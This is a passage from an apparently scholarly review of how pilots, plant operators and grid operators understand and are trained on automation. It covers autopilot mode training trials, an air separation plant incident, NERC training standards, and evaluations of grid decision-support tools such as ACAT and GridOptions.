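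The main measures can disagree, even for the same pilot and event. In the aborted takeoff, three pilots gave the right response and could explain it. One gave the right response without knowing the reason, three knew how the autothrottle works but left out the step, and thirteen had neither the knowledge nor the right response. Six pilots would have passed a test of knowledge alone and four would have passed a test of the response alone, but only three would have passed both.

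Asking pilots to predict what the automation will do comes closest to testing what a mental model is for, since a pilot who predicts correctly is not surprised. But the question prompts them to think about something they might otherwise have ignored. Asking pilots to explain what the automation did shows an instructor what they have misunderstood, but they usually explain it after the event and without time pressure. Pilots who have learned a safe response without the theory behind it can also score too low.

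Testing whether pilots intervene comes closest to what the job requires. The pilot has to notice the problem, understand enough of it and act in time, without anyone pointing to the automation. Mumaw and Billman suggest that appropriate control actions may be the "gold standard" for judging attention and awareness, because a pilot who acts correctly has probably completed the earlier steps.

A correct action is still weak evidence of a correct mental model. The pilot in Johnson and Pritchett's study who took over after 1,500 feet saved the aircraft without knowing what was wrong with it. That was enough for safety, but the pilot might have engaged the same wrong mode again on the next approach. Without further questions, it is also hard to interpret a failure such as that of the nine pilots who looked at VNAV ALT and did nothing.

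In the most informative test, therefore, pilots must respond to an unannounced event within a realistic time and give their explanation afterwards. Such tests take a lot of time for the data they produce. An hour in the 747 simulator produced fewer than a dozen events for each of twenty pilots, whereas Mauro and colleagues could give questionnaires to a whole room at once.

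## Training trials: whether teaching the automation's logic helps

Trials that compare groups with different training can show whether a different course would have helped the pilots in the simulator and questionnaire tests. The trials so far are small and differ in what they teach.

### What logic training teaches

Mauro and colleagues object to courses that only drill pilots in set procedures, because the automation can surprise a pilot as soon as conditions differ from those in the procedure. They want pilots to be able to answer four questions about every mode. The table gives the answers for altitude capture, the mode that levels an aircraft off as it nears the selected altitude. These answers combine Mauro and colleagues' scenario with the autopilot that Sherry, Feary and colleagues describe in *Autopilot Tutor*. Other autopilots differ in detail.

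| Question | Answer for altitude capture in a climb |
|---|---|
| What does the mode control? | The aircraft's pitch, which it lowers gradually, while the autothrottle holds the speed |
| Which data does it use? | The aircraft's altitude and rate of climb, and the selected altitude |
| What is its target? | Level flight at the selected altitude |
| What happens when it reaches the target, or doesn't? | On reaching it, the autopilot holds the altitude. If the pilot turns the vertical speed wheel first, the autopilot leaves capture and can fly through the altitude. If the pilot selects a new altitude that the aircraft has already passed, the aircraft may keep climbing |

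A pilot might hope to memorise the height at which capture begins, but it changes from flight to flight. On Sherry and colleagues' autopilot, the aircraft levels off along a circular path at 0.03 g, or 3% of the acceleration of gravity. The height this takes works like a car's braking distance:

h ≈ v² / 2a,

where v is the rate of climb and a is 0.03 g, about 0.97 feet per second squared. At 1,000 feet per minute, capture begins about 140 feet below the selected altitude. At 2,000 it begins about 575 feet below, and at 4,000 about 2,300 feet below. So in a very fast climb, a pilot who touches the vertical speed wheel 2,000 feet early may already be cancelling the level-off, while the same movement in a gentle climb would do no harm.

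The four answers explain how a mode works, but a pilot also has to decide when to use it. In 2000, Mumaw told a symposium in London that courses for computerised cockpits concentrated on "how" and needed to cover more of the "why" and "when". Boeing wanted pilots to have a "simple but complete" mental model, and it was preparing material on the 757 and 767 at three levels. A pilot would start with a task, such as an early descent, and read about the available choices and the traps in each. Links then led to the second level, which explained why each mode involved exists, what it does, when it is a good or bad choice and how it can surprise a pilot. The third level covered concepts that explain several modes, such as the descent path the flight management computer calculates.

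A model is hard to make both "simple" and "complete" unless someone specifies what it must be complete for. Under Heymann and Degani's formal methods, it must predict everything that matters for the pilot's task. Boeing was less exact and chose its topics based on the known difficulties of pilots and instructors. Mumaw also stressed that the company was producing inputs to training, not training itself. A formal check that the material improved performance was planned but had not yet been done.

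Sherry and colleagues took their teaching material from the autopilot's own software. They listed every behaviour the autopilot can produce as a combination of five outputs: how it controls pitch, how it controls thrust, and its targets for altitude, speed and vertical speed. The list showed that the mode annunciation is ambiguous, because the same pair of labels, "THRUST" and "V/S", can appear both when the aircraft is going to level off at its assigned altitude and when it is flying away from it.

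Their web-based tutor shows a working set of cockpit controls and displays. Extra labels show what each knob would do at that moment, and a marked band on the altitude scale shows where capture would begin. These aids fade as the pilot improves. In one drill, the aircraft is level at 5,000 feet and a controller clears it to 6,000. The pilot has to choose the right action from four, predict the new annunciation and name the behaviour that will follow. The right action includes both dialling in 6,000 feet and pulling the knob.

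Because the lessons come from the software, they should be correct even for rare combinations of conditions that an instructor might never have met. Sherry and colleagues suggest that pilots could use the tutor during layovers to relearn rules they have forgotten through ordinary flying, the kind of loss that Javaux described. They planned to compare the tutor with training from ordinary manuals, but the paper predates that experiment.

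### A control panel with and without an explanation

In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, Kieras and Bovair (1983) describe an experiment in which explaining how a device works helped people learn to operate it. Their opening example makes a reasonable case against such teaching, since almost anyone can place an overseas call but few people know how the telephone network works.

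Forty people learned to operate a panel of switches, buttons and lights to make one of the lights flash. Half of them learned only the steps. The other half first read that the panel fired the phasers of the starship *Enterprise*, studied a diagram of the system, and had to pass a quiz on it. Power flowed through an energy booster into two accumulators, a selector connected one accumulator to the phaser bank, and a button fired it. Everyone then had identical training in ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions.

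The group given the explanation learned a procedure in 194 seconds on average, compared with 270 for the other group. Across three later tests, that group used a correct procedure 80% of the time and the other group 67%. By the last test, a week later, the gap had narrowed, with rates of 78% and 71%.

A larger difference appeared when a procedure contained pointless steps. For example, if the booster's light stayed dark, nothing could fire, so there was no reason to press more buttons before reporting the fault. After a week, people who knew the explanation skipped such steps in 48% of the cases where they could, compared with 16% for the others.

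The explanation took people about 19 minutes to learn and saved them less than 13 minutes of training over the ten procedures. At that rate, it would have saved as much time as it took to learn after about 15 procedures, far fewer than a pilot has to learn.

The explanation also made one kind of mistake more common, in which people decided that the device could not work and gave up without pressing the firing button. By the proportions Kieras and Bovair give, the group with the explanation did this about 49 times and the other group about 15, although the group with the explanation made far fewer errors overall. Its members were reasoning from the model when they should have tried the button.

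In a second experiment, ten people had to discover the procedures while thinking aloud. All five who knew the explanation found a normal procedure almost at once, averaging 7.4 actions when the minimum was seven. Four of the other five began with a procedure that needs only five actions, but averaged 26. The second group caught up with practice, and by its third run through the malfunctions it needed about as many actions as the first group had needed in its second. An explanation therefore reduces trial and error, which matters more when a pilot is near the ground than when a student is using a harmless panel.

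The phaser bank was fictional, and a laboratory computer worked the lights. The story helped because it had the same structure as the panel's behaviour, so people could work out the next step from it. In a follow-up, *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, Kieras concluded that such information helps because people can infer the exact procedures from it, and that the system's overall function and general principles are not important.

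That conclusion favours the four questions over Boeing's broader aim of teaching why a mode exists. But people in the panel experiments only had to carry out a command they were given, so the experiments did not test how people choose between modes. A pilot often has several modes that would do the job and has to choose one that will still suit the situation five minutes later. Knowing each mode's purpose may help with that choice.

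### Two tutors for vertical navigation

A group at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a computer tutor for vertical navigation, in which the flight management system flies the programmed climb and descent. Chappell, Crowther and colleagues (1997) report in *The VNAV Tutor* that it improved conceptual understanding and practical use of vertical navigation among pilots moving to aircraft with advanced autoflight systems.

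Mitchell's *Human-Centered Design of Human-Computer-Human Dialogs in Aerospace Systems* describes a first evaluation with five pilots, all new to flight management systems. They learned the necessary actions well, and most of them understood how the flight management system and the autopilot's control panel work together. They were weaker at finding the information to confirm that they had set up the system correctly. This gap is worrying because a pilot who can't check an entry will learn of a mistake from the aircraft's path.

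A later evaluation at a US airline took about six hours per pilot. Each pilot answered a questionnaire and flew four lessons with the tutor and a special display of the vertical profile. The pilot then flew a fifth session without either, stopping for questions, and answered a similar questionnaire. Removing the display for the last session was a good precaution because it tested what pilots had learned rather than what they could read off the screen. But the evaluation mainly compared each pilot's answers on the two questionnaires. Mitchell describes no control group that spent the same six hours in the simulator without the tutor, so practice alone could account for some of the improvement.

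Feary, McCrobie and colleagues (1998), in *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding*, randomly divided 27 McDonnell Douglas MD-11 pilots into three groups. The first had no extra training. The second spent an hour and a half to two hours with a laptop tutor on the aircraft's vertical guidance logic the evening before the test. The third used the same tutor and then flew with a redesigned mode annunciation.

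The new annunciation showed what the aircraft was doing instead of how it was doing it. On the existing display, "PITCH" and "IDLE" could mean either that the aircraft had started its descent late and was returning quickly to the efficient path, or that the path was too steep and the aircraft was waiting for it to flatten out. The new display labeled the first case "LATE DESCENT" and the second "DESCENT OVERSPEED".

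All the pilots flew from Portland to Seattle in a simulator. The experimenters stopped the flight eight times to ask what the aircraft was doing and what it would do next. Pilots also had to assemble the next annunciation from sliding strips of possible words and numbers.

| Correct answers | No training, old display | Training, old display | Training, new display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling the next annunciation | 79% | 86% | 91% |
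| Describing the present situation | 65% | 70% | 80% |
| Describing the next situation | 79% | 77% | 83% |

According to the paper's summary, the training improved performance, but the results are weaker than that suggests. The trained pilots with the old display did not do significantly better than the untrained pilots on any measure, and they scored slightly lower on one. Only the group with both the tutor and the new display clearly outperformed the untrained pilots.

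The trial was so small that it could still have missed a real benefit. By chance, the untrained pilots were also the most experienced, with an average of 1,672 hours on the MD-11, against 1,022 for the training group and 604 for the group with the new display. If experience helps, this imbalance will have hidden some of the tutor's effect.

The new display's advantage is also hard to interpret. Feary and colleagues concede that the display made the test easier. Pilots using it had to pick one behaviour name for the next annunciation, while the others had to pick two separate modes, and the same behaviour names appeared on the answer sheets. No group used the new display without the tutor, so the trial cannot show whether the display would have worked as well alone.

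### From a light aircraft to a jet

If pilots learn principles, they should be able to use them on equipment they have never seen. Casner (2003) tested this in *Learning About Cockpit Automation* with 16 commercial pilots from local flight schools. Eight read a textbook on cockpit automation and flew five training flights in a small piston aircraft with a satellite navigation computer and an autopilot. All 16 then used a computer simulation of an airliner's automation, without instruction or a manual.

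The trained pilots completed 77% of the tasks on the first try, and the untrained pilots completed 54%. Some of the untrained pilots' success came from reading the key labels. A pilot who has to find the index page, for example, can press the key marked "INDEX" without understanding how the automation works. The untrained pilots did well only when such a label was available, while the trained pilots did about equally well either way.

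One of the harder tasks was to leave the programmed route and rejoin it on a given course. Three-quarters of the pilots with training managed it, compared with a quarter of those without. The textbook had taught the trained pilots to ask two questions about any such change: where am I going, and how am I going to get there? One pilot was stuck for about half a minute, then said the two questions aloud and quickly put together a procedure that worked.

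Casner credits this success to general concepts, because the knobs and procedures in the two aircraft were so different. But the trained pilots had also spent five flights programming routes and working with an autopilot, while the comparison group had no automation training. To separate the effect of the concepts from that of the practice, the study would have needed a third group that made the same flights but was taught only which buttons to press.

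The trained pilots, however, had little success with procedures that the light aircraft lacked, such as entering the aircraft's starting position. About half also failed to start a constant-rate descent, although they had mastered an almost identical procedure in the light aircraft. When the experimenter gave them the first step, they could generally finish at once. They had the knowledge but could not recall it when they needed it, like the pilots who knew how the autothrottle behaved but did not apply that knowledge during their aborted takeoff.

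Casner then trained 16 other pilots to compare two ways of teaching the same material. Pilots who studied the textbook on their own completed 98% of the tasks in flight without help, compared with 91% for those who had a personal lesson just before each flight and no reading. Good written material may therefore be enough to teach the concepts, if pilots can practise them soon afterwards.

### Working out a failure before hearing the answer

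In exploratory training, learners try to diagnose a problem themselves before they are told the answer. *Using problem-based exploratory training to improve pilot understanding of autopilot functions* (Van Leeuwen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) compared two versions of this method with more conventional teaching. It is the best designed of the aviation trials because all the pilots had the same information and the same amount of practice.

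The participants were 45 Dutch private and other general aviation pilots who could fly on instruments. The researchers excluded anyone qualified on a particular airliner because such pilots already know a good deal about automation. They divided the participants into three groups of 15 with similar experience. Everyone had 15 minutes of classroom teaching on how the autopilot works, a short familiarisation flight and two hours of training in a moving simulator of a light twin-engine aircraft at Delft University of Technology.

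The training introduced the autopilot's functions one by one and followed most of them with a failure. In one scenario, a blocked tube corrupted the airspeed reading during a climb. This made flight level change mode useless because it relies on airspeed, but vertical speed mode and altitude hold still worked because they don't. The pilots had to find the most capable modes that still worked, so they needed to know which sensors each mode relies on, which is the second of Mauro and colleagues' four questions.

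Each pilot flew every failure twice. The only difference between the groups was what happened the first time:

- The control group heard in advance what would fail and how to respond.
- The unguided group had to work it out alone.
- The guided group also had to work it out, but received two hints. The first narrowed down the possible causes and the second the possible solutions. One hint was "Can we find out at which heading we are currently flying?"

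Before the second attempt, all three groups learned the answer, so that everyone practised the correct response.

After a 15-minute break and a written quiz, the pilots flew six test scenarios, each with one failure. Four of the failures were new to them.

| Result | Guided exploration | Unguided exploration | Told the answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures diagnosed correctly | 74.3% | 51.4% | 48.6% |
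| Median score on ten multiple-choice questions | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Median number of scenarios solved in time | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Average time to select the best working modes | 121 or 125 seconds | 121 or 125 seconds | 152 seconds |

The guided pilots diagnosed significantly more failures than either of the other groups. The researchers describe six scenarios but seem to have scored seven items, because with 15 pilots the percentages give whole numbers of correct answers if each pilot was scored on seven. If so, guided pilots averaged 5.2 correct answers out of seven, and pilots who had heard the answers first averaged 3.4.

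The paper's text attributes both of the shorter solving times to the unguided group, so it is unclear which time belongs to which group. This hardly matters, because the two times differ by less than four seconds. In both the statistical tests and the abstract, only the unguided group was significantly faster than the control group. The guided group's result just missed the stricter significance threshold that the researchers set because they were making several comparisons.

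Solving times are weaker evidence than diagnoses here because they exclude pilots who never found the right modes, so a group can look fast if its slowest members aren't counted. The count of solved scenarios is also flawed, because in two of the six the autopilot itself switched to the best remaining mode and a pilot could succeed by doing nothing. Guidance helped pilots say what was wrong but, by this count, did not help them fix more of the problems.

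The unguided group practised diagnosing failures as often as the guided group. In the test, they chose the right modes faster than the control group but were not significantly better at saying what had failed. Van Leeuwen and colleagues think that pilots without hints may have searched too widely to find the principle behind the failure. They found no sign that the task had overloaded these pilots, since the two exploratory groups reported similar mental effort. A meta-analysis they cite, by Carolan and colleagues, also found that exploration with little guidance works less well.

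The three groups performed differently only when pilots had to apply what they had learned to an unannounced failure. Every group had learned the facts tested on the written quiz, such as which instruments depend on the air data computer, so a training department that looked only at the quiz would have concluded that the three methods were equally good.

Pilots did as well on the new failures as on the ones they had practised, even though they rated the new ones as more surprising and more effortful. This is the best sign in any of these trials that training can prepare people for something they have not seen. But the new failures were similar to the old ones. The pilots had practised with a failed radio navigation receiver and then met a failed satellite receiver, and had practised with one blocked pressure sensor and then met another. They could use the same method without having to think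 of a new kind of fault.

The trial also dealt with broken equipment, whereas much of the concern about automation surprise is with systems that work as designed. The pilots did not have to predict a mode change or remember an exception to a rule. Two hours was too short for some of them, who were struggling to select suitable modes even before anything failed. Because they were mostly middle-aged general aviation pilots, van Leeuwen and colleagues are cautious about applying the result to young airline pilots in their first course.

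### An air separation plant

The closest evidence to a control-room trial comes from a steelworks' gas supplier in Nanjing, China. Its plant separates oxygen, nitrogen and argon from air by cooling it. When the steelworks needs more oxygen, operators may have to raise output by 5% within 20 minutes, which takes 80 to 100 manual adjustments. The plant therefore uses a control algorithm to make the changes while an operator supervises.

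Yang, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow operator*, describe a serious failure of this arrangement. During an automatic change of output, an engineer recalibrated an important sensor so that it read about 2.6% too low. The algorithm relied heavily on that reading and began making the wrong adjustments. The operators did not understand what it was doing and let it continue until an alarm sounded. They then took over too slowly to keep the plant from passing the point at which it has to stop production. The disruption lasted six hours.

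The operators faced all three conditions that Woods and Sarter associate with surprise. The algorithm acted on its own, the operators could not interpret its actions, and the false reading hid the reason for them. Existing simulator training had not prepared them, because it covered running the plant by hand but not the algorithm.

Yang and colleagues responded with a virtual instructor, the "shadow operator", built around a control algorithm of the same general type. They based its five training modes on Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks kinds of learning from remembering facts up to judging and creating. They wanted operators to know the algorithm's behaviour well enough to shut it down when it makes a wrong decision, and to have the manual skill to take over. They report that the system helped novices learn skills more effectively and made changes of output safer.

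Both gains could come from better manual practice with a tireless instructor, even if the trainees never understood the algorithm. To show that they understood it, a trial would have to feed the algorithm a false reading, as in the accident, and record whether trained operators stepped in before the alarm.

The case is still useful because this algorithm is less transparent than an autopilot's mode logic. It uses a model fitted to the plant's behaviour to predict how the plant will respond, then calculates its adjustments. An instructor could still answer most of the four questions about it. It adjusts the plant's flows, it uses a known list of measurements, and its target is the cheapest steady operation that keeps the products pure. If it can't keep everything within limits, it protects the most important quantities first. But an operator could not predict each adjustment, and in the accident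 even the right answers would have helped only someone who also suspected the sensor.

### How long the gains last, and whether surprises become rarer

Only some of these trials can say anything about teaching logic as such, because the groups differed in other ways too.

| Trial | What the trained group had that the comparison group lacked | When the test took place |
|---|---|---|
| Kieras and Bovair | An explanation of the device | Straight after training, and again a week later |
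| Feary and colleagues | A tutor of up to two hours on vertical guidance logic | The next day |
| Casner | A textbook on automation and five flights using it | After the fifth flight |
| Van Leeuwen and colleagues | A chance to diagnose each failure first, with or without hints | After a 15-minute break |

The clearest evidence that explaining the logic helps therefore comes from a laboratory study of a toy panel. The one aviation trial that added lessons in logic and little else did not establish a benefit, either because the effect was too small or because there were too few groups. Van Leeuwen and colleagues taught every group the logic, so their result is about how to practise with it. Together, the trials support teaching people what a mode depends on and then having them use that knowledge on unannounced problems, with some help. They give little reason to expect explanation alone to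 help much.

None of the aviation trials tested pilots months later, although Van Leeuwen and colleagues say long-term effects would interest airlines most. If Javaux is right, pilots will forget the exceptions to a rule first. The advantage at the phaser panel shrank from 12 percentage points to 7 within a week, but part of that drop could be chance.

None of the researchers counted surprises in service either. The Dutch pilots in de Boer and Hurts's survey had about three surprises a year. Suppose that a course cut this by a quarter, and that surprises occur at random and at the same rate for every pilot in the same group. An airline would then need two groups of about 75 pilots, each keeping a diary for a year, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To detect the same reduction in surprises serious enough to report, which occur about 0.3 times a year per pilot, it would need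 about 730 pilots in each group. Rates vary between pilots, so the groups would have to be larger than this, but a large airline could manage the first study and perhaps the second.

Diaries could also mislead. Pilots who have just learned what the automation should do may notice oddities they used to overlook, so a successful course could increase the number of surprises they report. Researchers would do better to combine the diaries with recorded flight data, which would show how often crews let the aircraft leave its intended path before correcting it.

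### Training as a substitute for better design

These courses partly teach pilots to cope with a poor display. Feary and colleagues' tutor showed pilots how to work out from "PITCH" and "IDLE" which of several things the aircraft was doing, while the redesigned annunciation displayed this directly. A critic can fairly ask why pilots should spend an evening learning to decode a label that the manufacturer could have written more clearly, and why they should be blamed if they later decode it wrongly.

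Casner's two experiments give some indication of how much extra training a bad design requires. They used navigation computers from different manufacturers. Neither computer was more sophisticated, but one sometimes required different steps for the same task in different circumstances. Pilots who learned on that one completed fewer tasks on the first two flights. The difference had disappeared by the third flight, so training made up for the design, but every pilot who used that computer would need the extra practice. The experiments also used different aircraft and different pilots, so the comparison is rough.

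Mumaw argues for training because, although manufacturers can improve new cockpits, the aircraft they have already sold will stay in service for many years and the pilots who fly them need help now. Mauro and colleagues argue that better displays can help only to a limited extent, because automation has to cope with weather, traffic and constantly changing clearances and cannot become much simpler while doing so. Van Leeuwen and colleagues accept that training should not compensate for bad design, but defend it as a relatively quick and cheap improvement.

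These are good reasons to train pilots on the aircraft they have, but they are a much weaker defence of a new product that its designers can still change.

As a third approach, many airlines have told pilots not to use functions that the airlines considered too complex, or have taught only a limited use of them, according to Sherry and colleagues. This spares pilots a lesson that they might forget, but the automation can still switch by itself into a mode that the course left out.

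## Grid control rooms: required training and studies of machine-learning tools

Grid companies in North America must train their system operators, but they largely decide what operators need to know about the automation they use. NERC, the reliability body that investigated the 2011 blackout with FERC, sets the training standards.

### What the standards require

NERC's *Operations Personnel Training* (PER-005-2) requires each company to develop and deliver training based on a list of the real-time tasks its own operators perform to keep the grid reliable. The company must review the list and evaluate the training every calendar year. It must also verify at least once that each operator can do every task assigned to them. After adding or changing a task, it has six months to verify that its operators can do it. Companies responsible for the limits that matter most to the wider grid must also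 give emergency training on a simulator or something similar.

None of these requirements specifies what an operator must understand about software. A company that installs a decision-support tool therefore has to judge whether the tool changes a task on its list. "Relieve an overloaded line" could remain the same task whether operators work out the answer themselves or read it off a screen. The guidance attached to the standard defines success by the result, such as returning system load to normal limits, so an operator could pass by accepting a good recommendation without understanding it. Developers could also retrain the tool and change much of its advice without changing the wording of any task.

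NERC's *Specific Training for Personnel* (PER-006-1) is closer to what aviation researchers recommend. Since April 2021 it has required companies that run power plants to teach the staff who control the generators the logic of any protection systems and remedial action schemes that affect the plant's output. Both are forms of rule-based automation. The guidance suggests covering a scheme's purpose, the voltages and currents it measures, and what it does next, such as opening a breaker or reducing a generator's output. These topics largely match the four questions that Mauro and colleagues want pilots to be able to answer about a mode.

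PER-006-1, however, applies to plant staff, not to system operators, and its guidance limits the subject matter to the plant itself. A course could meet the standard without covering how several schemes interact across a network, which companies had failed to study before the 2011 blackout. The standard also sets no interval for refresher training, although the company must train staff again when a scheme's functions change. If plant staff forget rare exceptions, as Javaux thinks pilots do, one course will not be enough.

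### The tools in and near control rooms

Learned models are used in grid operations mainly to forecast demand, wind and sunshine. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, lists uses for machine learning in operations and planning. It says that machine-learning decision support "can assist" operators with real-time recommendations, but that wording doesn't establish that any particular tool already does so.

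Operators can learn how far to rely on a forecast because they see within hours whether it was right. Learning how far to rely on a recommendation is harder, because if an operator follows it and the grid stays secure, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.

The best-documented recommender in service is GridOptions at TenneT, the company that runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany. GridOptions checks for lines likely to overload within the next 24 hours and proposes changes to the connections inside substations. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-Abadi et al., 2025) calls it one of the first AI-based decision-support tools in a transmission company's control room and describes such deployments as still at an early stage.

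GridOptions finds these proposals with a search method called quality-diversity optimisation (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026, *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*). The method looks for a varied set of good solutions instead of a single best one. GridOptions therefore works more like an optimiser than a neural network that has learned which switch to open, although its developers call it AI-based. Operators can open a table showing the calculated load on each line under each strategy, and they can check the tool's answers against a calculation based on the physics of the grid.

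Language models are at an earlier stage. The National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory, has developed eGridGPT, a control-room assistant. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025) argues for such tools partly because even ordinary weather can cause many alarms. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents a version for handling alarms that runs on the company's own premises. According to Energy Central, an industry website, the pilot tests the assistant's recommendations in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid. The simulation can show whether a recommendation would overload part of the grid, but not why the language model made it.

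| Tool | Status | Kind of system | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tools | In use | Learned models | Predict demand and the output of wind and solar plants |
| GridOptions | In use at TenneT | Search, with calculated line loads for each result | Only advises |
| eGridGPT | Laboratory pilot | Language model, with a simulator checking its recommendations | Only advises |
| ACAT | Laboratory prototype | Neural network combined with a corrective-action algorithm | Only advises |

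At TenneT, an operator who accepts a strategy still has to arrange the switching, often by telephone, which leaves some time to catch a bad recommendation.

In July 2026, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), another US government laboratory, announced a partnership with Amazon Web Services. PNNL plans to develop AI systems for grid operators and test them in its simulated control room, where it earlier tested ACAT (PNNL, 2026).

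### A neural-network recommender and one engineer

ACAT, short for AI-Based Contingency Action Tool, recommends what to do when software predicts that losing a line or transformer would push the grid outside its limits. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, describe how it works:

1. The developers simulate many states of one particular grid, with different levels of demand and generation, and calculate which equipment losses would cause violations in each. They train a neural network on the results.
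2. When a new problem arises, an algorithm compares the grid's present state with known stable ones and works out a series of steps to reach a stable state.
3. The neural network checks whether those steps would cause further violations.
4. ACAT displays the steps as text on a large monitor.

In ACAT, a learned model checks the plans. If it fails to detect a violation, a harmful plan could reach the screen, and the operator would have to find the problem by running the plan in a separate simulator.

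The study had only one participant, because of pandemic restrictions and the time it required. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), which appears to report the same trial, describes him as a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems who had worked for several utilities and had experience of real-time control-room operation. He was highly qualified, but not a typical operator on shift.

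After a day that included training on ACAT and the simulated grid, he worked through seven scenarios on a standard 118-node test network. He solved each scenario with and without ACAT, on different days, and always had an operations manual. The researchers recorded his times and gave each solution an "action penalty", which rises with the amount of generation he changed and the equipment he switched. They also measured the violations left at the end and his heart-rate variability, which tends to fall as mental workload rises. After each scenario he answered questions and filled in questionnaires on trust and workload.

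| Scenario | Time without ACAT (seconds) | Time with ACAT (seconds) | Action penalty without ACAT | Action penalty with ACAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: high voltage in the north | 591 | Solved from memory | 2 | 1 |
| Easy: high voltage in the west | 462 | 103 | 77 | 296 |
| Easy: overloaded lines into the west | 417 | 630 | 568 | 491 |
| Medium: lost transformer in the south | 468 | 918 | 369 | 182 |
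| Medium: risk of voltage collapse in the north | 605 | 721 | 448 | 592 |
| Medium: voltage collapse in the west | 289 | 148 | 203 | 370 |
| Hard: possible blackout, analysis software fails | 560 | 746 | 565 | 876 |

The engineer was slower with ACAT in four of the six scenarios that allow a comparison. In three of those four, he used ACAT on his first attempt, so he may have been faster without it only because he had already seen the problem. The fourth scenario, a lost transformer, is better evidence that ACAT slowed him down. He had already solved it without ACAT, but he took almost twice as long with it and made more checks.

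His solution with ACAT then had half the action penalty, which Wenskovitch and colleagues take as a sign that the tool objectively helped. But the penalty also fell, from 369 to 285, when he repeated the same scenario without ACAT, so practice may explain part of the gain.

In the western voltage collapse, he worked out a complete solution on a trial console while ACAT was available. When he moved to the console that stood for the real grid, he left out a step because he was confident that fewer actions would be enough, and some violations remained. He had wrongly predicted the grid's behavior, not ACAT's. Even an operator who understands a tool perfectly could make the same mistake when leaving out part of its advice.

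The engineer rated his written procedures well above ACAT even in the hard scenario, where the usual analysis software could not find a solution and he might have been expected to trust the tool most. He removed every violation in that scenario with ACAT and nearly every one without it. In five of the seven scenarios he trusted ACAT less than the procedures on every scale, with averages of 1.7 to 2.3 out of 5 for ACAT and 3.0 to 3.3 for the procedures.

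One questionnaire item is close to a question about the engineer's mental model. His agreement with the statement "I know what will happen the next time I use ACAT" averaged 2.6 out of 5. He gave a lower rating, 1.9, to a statement that he understood how ACAT would help with his decisions. Both items are self-ratings, and many of the pilots Sarter and Woods studied did not know about the gaps in their own understanding, so a higher rating would not have shown that he could predict ACAT correctly.

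### What the engineer wanted to know

The engineer said that interpreting ACAT's output took longer than solving the problem without it. He complained that ACAT identified places on the grid by node number, whereas operators know substations by name. He also said that when ACAT recommended cutting off customers, it left out information an operator would need, such as the reactive power involved, which affects voltage. He felt he had not used ACAT enough to judge its reliability.

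He also objected to the advice itself. ACAT often recommended cutting power to customers, which operators treat as a last resort, and too rarely recommended raising generation. He solved every scenario without cutting anyone's power. ACAT never suggested some common remedies, such as switching a line or starting an idle power plant.

An instructor could turn several of these points into useful lessons without explaining the neural network. Operators could learn that ACAT tends to cut off customers too early and that they have to consider line switching themselves. They could also learn that its developers trained it only on the loss of lines or transformers, in a single grid whose connections never changed. An operator who knew this would have reason to doubt ACAT's advice when maintenance had changed the network.

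It would be better, though, to fix the tool by replacing node numbers with names and adding the missing remedies, just as it would have been better to fix the ambiguous display that Feary and colleagues' tutor taught pilots to decode. Wenskovitch and colleagues likewise conclude that making ACAT more transparent might not be enough to build trust, because its recommendations also had to improve.

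*Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust* (Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues, 2023) gives a more favourable summary of experiments with a recommender of this type on the same test network. A person working with the tool did at least as well as a person alone in 57% of scenarios, measured by how much they had to adjust generation and other continuous settings. The person with the tool did better than the tool alone in 83%. These percentages match four scenarios out of seven and five out of six, so they may well come from the same trial and should not count as independent confirmation. They suggest that the engineer improved ACAT's plans more reliably than the tool helped him improve his own.

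### GridOptions and its eight users

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, studied all eight people who used their tool, GridOptions, at work. All were senior operators at TenneT, which also employs two of the five researchers.

Each operator filled in a questionnaire about trust in AI and then worked through a realistic job split into eleven small tasks. Nobody failed a task, and four operators needed no help. Two asked only about the drawings that show the switches inside a substation, and the other two asked for help more often.

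Three of the eight returned for a second session, in which the researchers gave them broader tasks and recorded what they did. Two had done especially well in the first session, and the researchers added the third to see whether being less familiar with the tool made a difference.

| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the eleven tasks | 90 | 8 |
| Trust in AI decision support | 69 | 8 |
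| Usability | 92 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |
| Match between the operators' steps and the designers' expectations | 100 | 3 |

The eight operators were the tool's entire user group, so their results for the eleven tasks cover the whole group. They are much weaker evidence about operators elsewhere, or about new users who played no part in introducing the tool. The usability and workload scores come from three people, chosen mainly for their skill.

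The tasks tested whether operators could use the tool. In a typical session, the operator chooses a forecast and finds the hours in which lines will overload if nobody acts. The operator then brings up the proposed strategies, picks the best one, checks the line loads under it, and opens a drawing of the substation to see which switches to move. A person could do all of this correctly without understanding how the tool arrives at its strategies or why its search found these and not others.

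The operators sometimes skipped the drawing because they already knew which switches a strategy involved. Viebahn and colleagues attribute this to experience and the mental models it builds, which is probably right. Skipping the drawing saves time, but it also resembles the way pilots come to rely on a shortened rule that has always worked. If a new strategy differed from a familiar one by a single switch, an operator who skipped the drawing could miss the difference, at least until it was time to give the switching instructions.

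The study could not show whether this would happen, because the operators never received a poor strategy. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing whether the tool helps operators detect and deal with less ideal solutions. They also warn that results might differ under stress, and a workload score of zero suggests that these sessions involved very little.

Regardless of these scores, GridOptions has one advantage over ACAT, which is that it shows several strategies with evidence for and against each, so the operator has to compare them and can't simply accept or reject one answer. Viebahn and colleagues expect this to reduce both blind acceptance and needless rejection, but their study did not compare GridOptions with a version that shows a single recommendation.

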